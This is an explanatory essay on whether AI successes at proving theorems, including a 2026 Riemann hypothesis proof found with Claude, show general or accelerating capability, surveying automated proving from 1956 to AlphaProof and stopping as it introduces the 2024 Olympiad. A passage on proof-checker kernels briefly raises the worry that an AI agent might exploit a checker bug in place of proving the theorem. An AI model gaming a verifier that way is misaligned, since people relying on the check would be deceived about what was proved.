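# Does AI's success at proving theorems show accelerating capability or only better automated proof?

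## The question, and what would count as evidence

Automated theorem proving, a field of computer science about seventy years old, tries to make machines find mathematical proofs. For most of that time, automated theorem provers searched for proofs by applying fixed logical rules. In the 2020s researchers turned to language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. The early ones failed at school arithmetic, but by late 2026 later ones were settling famous open problems. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that governs how often prime numbers occur.

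The argument that followed was mostly about AI. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about advanced AI for decades and who called the problem the obvious "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) compared the result to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, which he wrote was also amazing but led to little outside chess. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) described both possibilities, including one in which AI solves the hardest mathematics and still struggles to plan a wedding.

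Yudkowsky and Marcus are closer than their tone suggests, because both tie AI's skill to whether its work can be checked. Yudkowsky expects the methods to extend to anything that one can definitely test, including building better AI. Marcus argues that formal checking is easy to get in mathematics but hard to get elsewhere. They differ on how much of the world's work can be checked, and on whether AI research can be.

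### Two questions, four readings

"Is AI becoming more capable?" combines two questions, one about breadth and one about rate. The first is whether the ability behind the theorems is narrow, confined to proofs and perhaps code, or is general capability, meaning ability across many different tasks, including tasks for which the system had no special training. The second is whether ability is accelerating, which means that the yearly gain is itself growing. Ability that rises by the same amount each year can also pass many milestones.

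The answers combine in four ways. Each combination's predictions are easiest to state in terms of success rates (problems solved divided by problems attempted).

| Reading | In mathematics | In work that no machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow, steady | Success rates on a fixed set of problems rise by similar steps each year | Little movement |
| Narrow, accelerating | The yearly steps get larger | Little movement, so the gap to mathematics widens ever faster |
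| General, steady | Similar steps each year | Scores rise alongside mathematics, also by similar steps |
| General, accelerating | The yearly steps get larger | Scores rise alongside mathematics, and their steps get larger too |

A burst of new theorems is consistent with every row of the table. Even narrow, steady improvement would produce one if many open problems were about equally hard, because they would all come within reach at nearly the same time. A company could also produce one by spending more computing power on more problems. A count of successes cannot separate these cases, so it matters a great deal that the number of attempts is missing. When OpenAI released hundreds of results in October 2026, Marcus (2026) complained in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that the company had disclosed neither its procedure nor its failure rate. He wrote that the system might be a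 real step towards general intelligence or a clever use of proof-checking software with no generality at all, and that the announcement gave almost no way to tell.

Breadth also comes in degrees. In Williams's version of the narrow view, the skill is limited to abstract fields "like math and coding". Such a skill would be narrow by most people's standards, but it could still matter a great deal for how fast AI improves, because AI systems are made of mathematics and code.

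### What a proof assistant checks

A proof is an argument that derives a statement, step by step, from statements already accepted. Mathematicians write proofs for each other and leave out what a colleague can fill in. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, point out that these proofs often contain gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes. They argue that people must be able to share and understand a proof, and that the AI proofs of 2026 fall short of this. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines a formal proof as one in which every step has been checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In practice, this checking requires a computer.

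A proof can meet one of the two standards and fall far short of the other. Alpöge's proof runs to 17 million lines of code, and it can be formally flawless even if nobody has learned anything from it yet. That is a real shortcoming for mathematics, but it matters less for judging ability, since a system that finds a valid argument has still found it even if nobody learns from it.

A proof assistant is software that checks a proof it is given, whereas an automated theorem prover searches for one. AI developers mostly use Lean, a proof assistant that Leo de Moura introduced at Microsoft in 2013. A person or an AI writes the statement and the proof as code, and a small core program, the kernel, checks whether each step follows. Most proofs draw on a shared library, mathlib, which, according to Hales, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

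Formalisation means rewriting ordinary mathematics in such code. It used to be very slow. Formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres in three dimensions, took around 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced an AI formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which took 11 days and came to 13 million lines. The proof was already known, though, and rewriting a known proof is a different feat from finding a new one. A count of "theorems proved in Lean" can easily mix the two.

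Kernels can have bugs. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models had become good at finding them, and a worry that an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of doing the proof. Breitner had not seen an agent try this unless somebody asked it to. The usual precaution is to run a proof through several checkers written by different programmers, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge's proof was checked this way. Two of the checkers have an added safeguard, a formal proof (which takes set theory for granted) that no false proof can get past them.

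None of this establishes that the code states the theorem people had in mind. A post on Xena, a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives an example (*…and the proof is checked in Lean*, 2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Suppose somebody types into Lean that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3. The code compiles, but the statement is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This slip does little harm, since a false statement has no proof. A slip that made the statement easier to prove than the real theorem would be worse, because a proof could then pass every check without proving the theorem.

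The Riemann zeta function has no value at the point 1, but a function in Lean needs a value everywhere, so the software fills in a placeholder. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recall that Loeffler's first formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis did not exclude that point, and that nobody had worked out what the placeholder was. Had it been 0, that statement would have been trivially false. It turned out to be (γ − log 4π)/2, where γ is Euler's constant, or about −0.98. The statement now in mathlib excludes the point anyway.

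The amount a person still has to read varies widely. For the Riemann release, Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts it at about twenty lines, while the machine checks 175,187 files, and experts had already vetted the line that states the hypothesis. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom formalised in 2026, depends on some 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. The same post looks at 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code. In about 38 of them, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but anyone who uses "checked in Lean" as a measure of ability has to look at which statements Lean checked.

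### Checking, training and trust

A formal proof is the clearest example of a verifiable task, one whose answer a machine can check easily and reliably. Code with good tests is another. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts, a program scores each one, and training shifts the model towards the attempts that scored well. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted by Willison (2025), says an AI can practise a task this way if it can start afresh, make a great many attempts, and be rewarded automatically for each one. In another extract that Willison (2025) posted that December, Karpathy called this kind of training the major new stage of that year and credited it with teaching models to break problems into intermediate steps. Models trained this way to work at length before answering are called reasoning models.

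Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, predicts that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, and names five properties that make a task easy to train on.

- People agree on what a good answer is.
- A check takes seconds.
- Many checks can run at once.
- The check tracks quality closely, with little noise.
- Answers can be ranked, and do not merely pass or fail.

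Proofs in Lean do well on most of these, with two exceptions. Very long proofs are slow to check (the Fermat code needed a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory), and a proof either passes or fails, though Wei notes that averaging over many problems gives a graded score. Plenty of other work does badly. Checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a new diet in one sentence, but finding out whether it helps people takes years.

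Checking also allows a less reliable system to be useful. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent try. With 500 tries and a perfect checker, the chance of getting at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or over 99%. The checker rejects the failures, so the user doesn't need to trust the model. Without a checker, the user has 500 answers and no way to identify a correct one, and an answer picked at random still has only a 1% chance of being right. We should therefore expect AI to do well at proving theorems even if its ability is narrow, which limits what that success can show about breadth.

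### From theorems to self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI does enough of the work of building better AI that each generation speeds up the development of the next. In *The five most important debates in AI right now*, Lee and Thompson (2026) define it more strictly, as the threshold past which AI systems could improve themselves without human intervention. They list what would have to be true for it to be near. AI would have to get better and faster at writing code every few months, and move from narrow fixes to open-ended problems. Engineers would have to hand over more work to AI with no loss of quality. Researchers at the leading labs would have to judge AI's work to be better than the best human coders' work, and outside evaluators would have to agree.

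Those conditions concern engineering. To get all the way from "proves theorems" to "improves itself", an argument needs at least these links:

1. The skill carries over from proofs to the code and mathematics that go into building AI.
2. It also reaches research judgement, the skill of choosing which questions, ideas and experiments are worth pursuing.
3. Skilled work is what holds AI research back. If researchers mostly wait for chips, or for long experiments to finish, cleverer assistants help less.
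4. The gains compound, so that each generation adds more to the next than the growing difficulty of the problems takes away.

Theorems bear most directly on the carry-over to code and mathematics. Williams notes that the Riemann problem seems akin to the mathematical optimisation used to make models more capable. Theorems bear less directly on research judgement, because the worth of an idea may show only after a long and noisy experiment, and Wei's list marks such tasks as hard to train on. A chain like this is also weaker than it feels. If each of the four links had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it (an invented figure), the whole chain would hold with probability 0.8⁴, about 41%.

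### How far a result should move anyone

A result favours one reading over another only so far as that reading made the result more likely. In the form that statisticians use:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result if general ÷ probability of the result if narrow)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that someone starts at even odds between "general" and "narrow". AI then proves a burst of theorems, which this person judges had probability 0.7 under "general" and 0.5 under "narrow". The ratio is 1.4, so the odds go from 1:1 to 1.4:1, and the probability of "general" rises from 50% to only 58%. Because only the ratio changes the odds, the answer would still be 58% if the two probabilities had been 0.007 and 0.005, even though the burst would have been far more surprising.

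Ten proofs from one model using one method are not independent tests, so the ratio of 1.4 cannot be applied in full to each theorem. Doing so would raise the probability to 97%. Once the model has proved a few theorems, we would expect more under either reading, and the ratio for the next theorem falls towards 1. The same caution applies to judging whether improvement is steady or accelerating. A series of success rates on the same problems over several years would change those odds.

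Suppose the same model tries a task that no machine can check and that it wasn't specially trained for, such as planning a research programme that experts would later judge worthwhile. Say success has probability 0.4 under "general" and 0.1 under "narrow". The ratio is 4, so a success would raise our observer's estimate for "general" from 58% to 85%. A failure, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, would lower it to 48%, slightly below the starting point, so one such trial can outweigh the whole burst of theorems.

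But people have to judge the plans, and they make mistakes. If the experts wrongly pass a fifth of the bad plans and wrongly fail a fifth of the good ones, the chance of a pass becomes 0.44 under "general" and 0.26 under "narrow". The ratio between them falls from 4 to about 1.7, and a pass raises the observer's confidence in "general" from 58% to 70% instead of 85%.

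## 1956 to 2019: proof by rule-based search

Computers were finding proofs decades before anyone trained a language model, and a few of those proofs answered questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to answer. The programs were indisputably narrow, so their successes are a good test of how much solving a problem shows about general capability.

In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw completed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in elementary logic. It worked backwards from the target statement and used rules of thumb to choose which steps to try. They tested it on the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the book in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program proved 38 of the chapter's first 52 theorems, and its proof of one was shorter than the book's. According to *The Logic Theorist and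 its children*, the program's makers named it as one of the authors of an article about the shorter proof, which the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* apparently turned down.

In 1958 Simon and Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. Deep Blue fulfilled the chess prediction after 39 years, and the proof of the Robbins conjecture fulfilled the other after 38, if that conjecture counts as important. After making these predictions, Simon and Newell also proposed that general intelligence requires only the processing of symbols by rules, which would make the Logic Theorist a small early example of how it works.

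### One rule and too many ways to use it

The next big step was resolution, a rule of inference that suited machines better than people. In *A Machine-Oriented Logic Based on the Resolution Principle* (1965), Robinson pointed out that logicians had always kept each step small enough for a person to grasp at once, and that a computer doesn't need this. He replaced the usual collection of small rules with the single, larger rule of resolution.

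Resolution works on clauses, which are lists of statements joined by "or". If one clause contains a statement and another contains its negation, the program may cancel the two and join whatever is left into a new clause. From "P or Q" and "not P or R" it infers "Q or R". This is valid because R must be true if P is true, and Q must be true if P is false.

To prove something, the program adds its denial to the known facts and looks for a contradiction, which appears as a clause with nothing left in it. Let P be "it rained", Q "the sprinkler ran" and R "the lawn is wet". A proof that the lawn is wet goes like this:

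1. P or Q (it rained or the sprinkler ran)
2. not P or R (if it rained, the lawn is wet)
3. not Q or R (if the sprinkler ran, the lawn is wet)
4. not R (the denial of what we want to prove)
5. Q or R, from 1 and 2, because P cancels
6. R, from 3 and 5, because Q cancels
7. the empty clause, from 4 and 6, because R cancels

The proof needs three inferences, but the rule doesn't specify which three. A program that tries every pair of clauses, round by round, makes 17 inferences: 4 in the first round, 8 in the second and 5 in the third, where it finds the contradiction. The number of unnecessary inferences grows very quickly with more facts. A hundred clauses form 4,950 pairs, and in the worst case, where every pair yields a new clause, the program holds 5,050 clauses after one round and over 12 million after two.

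Statements about all numbers or all shapes make this worse, because the search may never end. Robinson gave an example with two clauses, which amount to "0 is a natural number" and "the successor of any natural number is a natural number". From these, resolution derives that 1 is a natural number, then 2, then 3, without end. Robinson called the raw procedure "very inefficient" and ended the paper with ways to prune the search.

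Pruning became the main work of the field. Larry Wos, who entered the field in 1963 at Argonne National Laboratory, approached pruning with strategies he had partly learned from playing poker. In a profile of Wos, Obermiller (1997) describes his most powerful idea, which was to forbid any conclusion based only on general information, with nothing specific to the problem at hand. In the lawn example, if only the denial counts as specific to the problem, this rule cuts the 17 inferences to 8. Even so, Wos recalled that for years the programs worked on textbook problems a college sophomore could easily solve.

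### The Robbins conjecture

Boolean algebra is the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 Edward Huntington showed that three equations are enough to derive all its laws. Two of them say that order and grouping don't matter when terms are added. Herbert Robbins then conjectured that a simpler equation could replace the third:

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here + means "or" and n means "not". Neither man could prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski gave the problem to students and colleagues for years.

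People first reduced the Robbins problem to one a program could solve. McCune (1996) recounts in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* that Wos suggested looking for extra conditions that would settle it if they held. In the early 1980s his colleague Steve Winker proved by hand, with some insight from the output of theorem provers, that it would be enough to show that two elements C and D exist with n(C + D) = n(C). William McCune, also at Argonne, gave that task to EQP, a new prover he had written for equations only. EQP found a proof on 10 October 1996, after about eight days on one processor and with about 30 megabytes of memory.

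EQP had a good deal of help. It treated x + y and y + x as the same expression, which saves trivial steps but allows two expressions to match in very many ways. McCune had it keep only the simplest matches. This sometimes cut the number of inferences from a pair of equations from millions to tens, but it risked blocking every route to a proof. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Robbins equation*, adapted from an article by McCune, reports fourteen searches of several days each, or about five weeks of processor time in total. *Introductory Comment to Pages concerning the Solution of Robbins Problem* (Marciszewski, 1997) quotes McCune as saying that it was not a matter of "pushing a button". McCune ran the program, watched the output, changed the settings and ran it again.

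The *New York Times* reported that people would have called the proof creative if a person had thought of it. Wos called it a sign of "reasoning power", but he doubted that a machine like HAL 9000, the talking computer in the film *2001*, would be built soon, and he thought that building one had little to do with his field. He expected automated reasoning to spread to work such as designing circuits and checking programs.

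On the day the *Times* story appeared, Burkhead (1996) set out essentially the narrow reading in a mailing-list post, *breakthrough in AI*. Proving a theorem about Boolean algebra is different from proving one about complex analysis. People had supplied the conjecture. The programs did not write the next generation of programs, and nobody at Argonne was trying to make them do so. People still argue about breadth, research judgement and self-improvement in much the same terms, though these questions were easier to answer in 1996.

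### A yes-or-no question with 200 terabytes of proof

A SAT solver is a program that checks whether the variables in a list of clauses can be set to true or false so that all the clauses hold. In 2016 a SAT solver settled whether every positive whole number can be coloured red or blue so that no three numbers with a² + b² = c² all have the same colour. The mathematician Ronald Graham had offered a $100 prize for solving this problem. The best earlier result was a colouring of the numbers up to 7,664, and nobody knew whether all the positive whole numbers could be coloured this way.

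*Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proved that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour, and that the numbers from 1 to 7,825 cannot. The encoding gives each number a variable, which is true if the number is red and false if it is blue. Each triple, such as 3, 4 and 5 (3² + 4² = 5²), adds one clause requiring at least one of its numbers to be red and another requiring at least one to be blue. After simplification, the problem for 7,825 had 3,745 variables and 14,672 clauses.

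The program could not try all the colourings, because 3,745 variables allow 2³⁷⁴⁵ of them. Instead, it split the problem into a million cases, each with some colours already fixed, and kept splitting each case until a short contradiction appeared. The running time depends heavily on which number is fixed next. Heule and colleagues estimated that the job would take about 300,000 processor hours with the solver's standard settings. They tuned the settings by hand for this problem and cut this to 35,000 hours, or about two days on 800 processor cores.

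Checking the colouring for 7,824 takes a second. The proof that none exists for 7,825 was almost 200 terabytes, but the team extracted a 68-gigabyte file that anyone can use to regenerate the proof. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes a later check of all million cases with a formally verified program. That check still assumes the clauses express the original question correctly, but the code that produces them is only 19 lines long, so a person can read it.

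The last step of the argument is easy to follow. Once the colour of 2,520 is fixed, to rule out swapping red and blue throughout, every valid colouring of the numbers up to 7,824 gives 5,180 and 5,865 one colour and 625 and 7,800 the other. But 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², so 7,825 can't be either colour. The only known reason those four numbers must have those colours was the enormous case analysis. Heule and colleagues wrote that, to a human reader, such proofs are "a giant heap of random information".

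### Proofs that people had planned

Two better-known computer proofs are weaker evidence about what machines could discover. The four-colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that a smallest map needing five colours would have to contain at least one arrangement of regions from a long list, and that such a map can't contain any of them. People devised this argument, and a computer ran the tests that ruled out each arrangement.

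Many mathematicians disliked the result. In the encyclopedia entry *four color problem*, Appel recalls a colleague's remark that God would not allow so beautiful a theorem "such an ugly proof". Twenty years later Brown (1996), in *The Four Colour Problem*, still called the use of computers in proofs contentious, since a machine might make an error somewhere in millions of computations. Robertson, Sanders and colleagues (1996), in *A new proof of the four-colour theorem*, simplified the argument but still needed a computer. Toft and Jensen note in *Problem 2.1* that Georges Gonthier later put the proof into a form that general proof-checking software could verify. That answered much of the worry about errors, but the plan of the proof still didn't come from a machine.

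The Kepler conjecture says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the usual pyramid of cannonballs. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in 1998. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, Hales (2024) recalls that twelve referees spent years checking it until they were exhausted and quit. He started Flyspeck, the project to formalise the proof, partly to bypass the referees.

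The proof that Flyspeck checked consists of 300 pages of text and three programs. One program lists every pattern of neighbouring balls that a counterexample could have, another shows that each pattern is impossible, and the third proves the inequalities the argument relies on. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) report in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that checking the nearly one thousand inequalities took about 5,000 processor hours. The project also corrected hundreds of small errors. People had to rework the argument before software could check it. Hales rebuilt it around a better way to cut space into pieces, which Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007, and the team broke long proofs into shorter ones.

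Tarski had found a more general method that can, in principle, decide any statement of a certain type about real numbers. One such statement implies the Kepler conjecture, but Hales calls the method "thoroughly impractical" on a problem of this size. People supplied the plan that made the problem small enough to compute.

EQP and the SAT solver each produced a proof when no person had an argument for the machine to check. But the distinction between finding a proof and checking one is not perfectly sharp, because EQP relied on Winker's lemma and the SAT solver relied on settings that its users had tuned.

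### What the precedent supports

EQP settled a question that had been open for some sixty years, yet it could not do arithmetic homework or summarise a newspaper article. Solving an open problem is therefore not, by itself, evidence of breadth. In the odds formula, the chance of such a result under "narrow" is well above zero, so the result is weak evidence of breadth unless something else about it would be surprising from a narrow system. How long a problem stays open measures how hard it is for people, and some problems are hard for people because finding the proof takes a long and tedious search, which a computer can do easily.

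The precedent has limits too, because the methods did not spread across mathematics. Dubuque (1996), in *brute-force vs. intuition*, gave an example shortly after the Robbins proof. A ring is a system with addition and multiplication, and in some rings xy and yx can differ. Nathan Jacobson used a deep theory of the structure of rings to prove that they never differ if every element x equals some higher power of itself, xⁿ, where n may vary from one element to the next. When n is a fixed small number, this condition is a single equation, and provers of the time could handle it. Experts thought the general theorem, whose condition is not a single equation, was far out of the provers' reach.

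A method that solved one problem could not simply be reused on the next. The Robbins question was open only for infinite algebras, which a SAT solver cannot describe directly because its list of variables is finite. Heule and colleagues left it to future research to find settings that would work on such hard problems without special tuning. Someone also had to notice that a problem suited the program and then translate it. Suitable problems were often obscure. Argonne National Laboratory's *Corrections and Comments on Robbins Story in the NY Times* mentions a few theoretical applications of the Robbins theorem and no practical ones. In the late 2010s researchers were starting to train neural networks to choose the next step of a search, but people still had to supply the problem in formal code.

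The older record thus shows that a narrow program can solve an open problem that somebody has chosen and encoded for it. It offers no precedent for one system that solves open problems in many unrelated fields, starting from statements in ordinary mathematical language. Calling such a system narrow would need another argument, such as that proofs in all those fields are easy to check.

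## 2020 to 2024: language models paired with proof checkers

EQP and the 2016 SAT solver chose each step using rules that people had written and tuned. From 2020 on, researchers instead used language models trained on existing proofs to suggest steps. A checking program still tested every step, so a bad suggestion could waste time but not produce a false proof.

### GPT-f: propose, check, search, retrain

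*Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving* (Polu and Sutskever, 2020) described GPT-f, a language model that OpenAI had trained to write proofs for the proof assistant Metamath. At every step of a Metamath proof, the prover picks a theorem from the library and fills in its variables so that its conclusion matches the goal. Any assumptions of the theorem then become new goals.

Suppose the goal is to prove 3 + 2 = 5, and the prover picks the theorem that if A = B and B = C, then A = C. Matching this to the goal makes A stand for 3 + 2 and C for 5, but it doesn't determine B, which could be any expression. If the prover writes 4 + 1 for B, it gets two easier goals. The first, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1, takes a few steps to prove, and the second, 4 + 1 = 5, follows from the library's definition of 5. Polu and Sutskever suspected that older provers were weak partly because they could not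 come up with expressions like 4 + 1, which a language model can write directly.

GPT-f worked in a loop:

1. The model reads a goal and writes 32 possible next steps.
2. The checker tries each one, throws out the invalid ones and lists the new goals that the valid ones create.
3. The search moves to the most promising open goal, which at first means the one reached by the steps that the model rated most probable. It repeats this up to 128 times.
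4. Finished proofs join the training data, and the model trains again. It also learns to predict which goals it will manage to prove, and these predictions guide the next round of searches.

GPT-f proved 56% of about a thousand theorems held out of its training, compared with 21% for the best earlier system. Polu and Sutskever measured where the improvement came from on a similar set of theorems. A model with 700 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) proved 32% without earlier training on ordinary text. Training it first on web pages, then on mathematics and code, raised this to 43%. Two rounds of retraining on its own proofs raised it to 47%. The last nine points or so came from searching longer and trying each theorem 32 times instead of 4. With those settings, GPT-f could propose up to 262,144 steps per theorem, so its success rate partly depends on how much computing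 OpenAI used.

The Metamath community accepted 23 of GPT-f's proofs into its main library because they were shorter than the existing ones.

Polu and Sutskever thought that proving theorems very likely requires general and flexible reasoning, so that progress in one is progress in the other. This is an early statement of the general reading, but one of their experiments fits it badly. They asked the model to prove sums of numbers with up to nine digits. A version trained without such proofs succeeded on 12 out of 100, although it could prove 40% of the ordinary library theorems. Adding 100 examples to the training data raised the score to 76, and two rounds of retraining raised it to 92. Proving a sum in Metamath takes about 48 small steps, so it is harder than writing down the answer, but the steps repeat a routine that children learn at school. The model needed examples of that routine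 before it could follow it reliably.

### Better searches and rough drafts

A single proof step can create several goals, and the proof fails if any one of them can't be proved. *HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving*, by Lample, Lachaux and colleagues at Meta (2022), describes a system that estimates the chance of proving each goal and multiplies the estimates. A step that leaves goals with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 scores only about 0.08. The team also retrained the model continuously while the searches ran, which raised the success rate on Metamath theorems it had never seen from 61% to 72%, with 32 attempts per theorem. The paper's headline figure of 82.6% is less informative because it counts theorems that the system had attempted during training.

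In *Draft, Sketch, and Prove*, Jiang, Welleck and colleagues (2022) used mathematics written in ordinary language, which is far more plentiful than formal mathematics. A large language model drafts an informal proof. A language model then turns the draft into a formal outline with gaps, and a conventional rule-based prover tries to fill them. To show that 10a ≤ 28a² + 1, for instance, the draft completes a square, the outline lists the intermediate inequalities, and the prover checks that each follows.

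"Draft, Sketch, and Prove" tested whether proof outlines could help a rule-based prover on miniF2F, a set of school competition problems written in formal code. The prover alone solved 20.9% of the test problems. It solved 39.3% with outlines based on human proofs and 38.9% with outlines based on a model's drafts. Nobody checked the drafts, but one with mistakes could still be useful because only the finished formal proof had to be correct.

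### AlphaGeometry and its invented theorems

All these systems learned from proofs that people had formalised, and few such proofs existed. Jiang and colleagues put the largest collection at under 0.6 gigabytes. In January 2024 Google DeepMind presented AlphaGeometry, which generated its own training data.

Many geometry proofs depend on adding a point that the problem doesn't mention. For example, to show that the angles at B and C are equal in a triangle ABC where AB and AC are equal, we can mark D, the midpoint of BC. The triangles ABD and ACD then have three matching sides, so their angles match. A rule-based engine can quickly work out everything that follows from the points it has, but its rules don't introduce D. Finding D is difficult in the same way as finding 4 + 1 in the Metamath example.

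Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, taught a model to add points by working backwards from proofs:

1. A program drew nearly a billion random figures.
2. A rule-based engine derived all the facts it could about each figure.
3. For each fact, the program traced which points the proof had used.
4. If the proof used a point that wasn't needed to state the fact, the program deleted that point from the problem and made adding it a step of the proof.

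This produced 100 million different theorems with proofs, and about 9 million of the proofs involved an added point. The model trained on them was small, with 151 million parameters, and its training data included no human writing. The engine tries each problem first. If it gets stuck, the model suggests a point and the engine tries again.

The test was 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading competition for school students, dating from 2000 onwards. These were the problems that people could translate into the system's special geometry language, about three quarters of the geometry problems they considered. Trinh and colleagues compared several methods:

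| Method | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, OpenAI's general model, writing proofs in ordinary language | 0 |
| Rule-based engine alone | 14 |
| Engine, with GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Engine, with points suggested by hand-written rules | 18 |
| AlphaGeometry (engine, with points suggested by the trained model) | 25 |

Later work made the trained model look less essential than it does from these numbers. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, solved 21 of the 30 problems on a laptop with older methods, including one from the 1970s that turns a figure into equations. Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, matched AlphaGeometry's 25 without a neural network by adding points at random. Adding simple preferences, such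 as for points where three lines meet, raised their total to 28. They also report that one of AlphaGeometry's 25 proofs is wrong.

Duan and colleagues' rule-based engine was about 20 times as fast as AlphaGeometry's and could handle some arguments that the older engine couldn't. AlphaGeometry's model clearly helped when paired with the older engine, so the new result doesn't mean the model was useless. Still, the result shows that random guesses and a fast engine are enough for a near-gold score on these problems, without any learned insight, which makes the score very weak evidence of anything general.

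AlphaGeometry 2, which Google DeepMind used at the 2024 Olympiad, shows another way a success rate can mislead. It solved 84% of the IMO's geometry problems from 2000 to 2024, while the original solved 54%. But Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues had also extended the geometry language to express 88% of the problems instead of 66%, as they report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025). Among the problems each version could express, the success rate rose from about 82% to 95%. If that rate had stayed at 82%, the wider language would still have raised the overall rate to about 72%, assuming the added problems were no harder than the rest. On that assumption, more than half of the improvement came from people making more problems expressible.

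### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, announced in July 2024, applied GPT-f's loop to Lean on a much larger scale. It borrowed its training method from AlphaZero, the company's program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Unlike a chess program, which can always practise from the same opening position, a prover needs a supply of different problems. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team created one.

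AlphaProof's developers trained a version of Gemini, Google's general language model, to translate problems from ordinary language into Lean. It turned about 1 million problems into about 80 million Lean statements, producing many versions of each. When experts checked its translations of 50 Olympiad problems, only 60% were right. But a mistranslated problem is usually still a definite mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could practise by trying to prove or disprove it.

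The prover itself was a network with 3 billion parameters. It trained first on code and mathematical text, and then on human proofs from mathlib. After that came reinforcement learning:

1. The system picks a statement and decides at random whether to try to prove or disprove it. It favours new statements and ones that it has solved on some recent attempts but not on others.
2. The network suggests steps and estimates how many more the proof will need. A search uses both to decide where to look, and Lean carries out the steps.
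3. If Lean accepts a complete proof or disproof, it goes into the training data. Failed attempts don't.
4. The network trains on the new data, with a penalty for each step so that it learns to prefer short proofs.

This stage took about 80,000 TPU days, where a TPU day is one of Google's AI chips running for a day. Producing the 80 million statements took another 100,000 TPU days.

When AlphaProof still could not solve a problem, it trained further on that problem. Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate results, and AlphaProof ran its training loop on these and the original problem together. This adapted the prover to a single problem without human intervention, whereas McCune had adjusted EQP's settings by hand between runs on the Robbins problem. The extra training required a great deal of computation.

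Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on 258 past non-geometry IMO problems and on 189 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. Experts had translated all the problems into Lean by hand.

| Average computing per problem | IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU days, with training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
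| 500 TPU days, with training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The bottom row represents 360,000 times as much computing as the top row, but less than twice as many of the IMO problems solved. Any comparison between systems has to account for differences in computing.

On miniF2F, the best rate that Hubert and colleagues list from before the 2024 Olympiad was 43.4%, only a little above the 41.0% that Lample and colleagues had reached in 2022. AlphaProof solved 96.3% with two TPU minutes per problem and 99.6% with the most compute it was given. However, it took a version of the test in which its makers had corrected faulty problems. Its training also used 80,000 chip days, compared with 1,360 for Lample and colleagues' prover, though on different chips. The jump looks like acceleration, but we can't tell from these figures alone how much of it came from better methods and how much from more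 compute.

### The 2024 Olympiad

Old problems may be in a model's training data, so new competition problems are a more reliable test. Google DeepMind froze AlphaProof's main training and settings before the organisers released the 2024 IMO problems. The contest has six problems worth seven points each, and students get two four-and-a-half-hour sessions.

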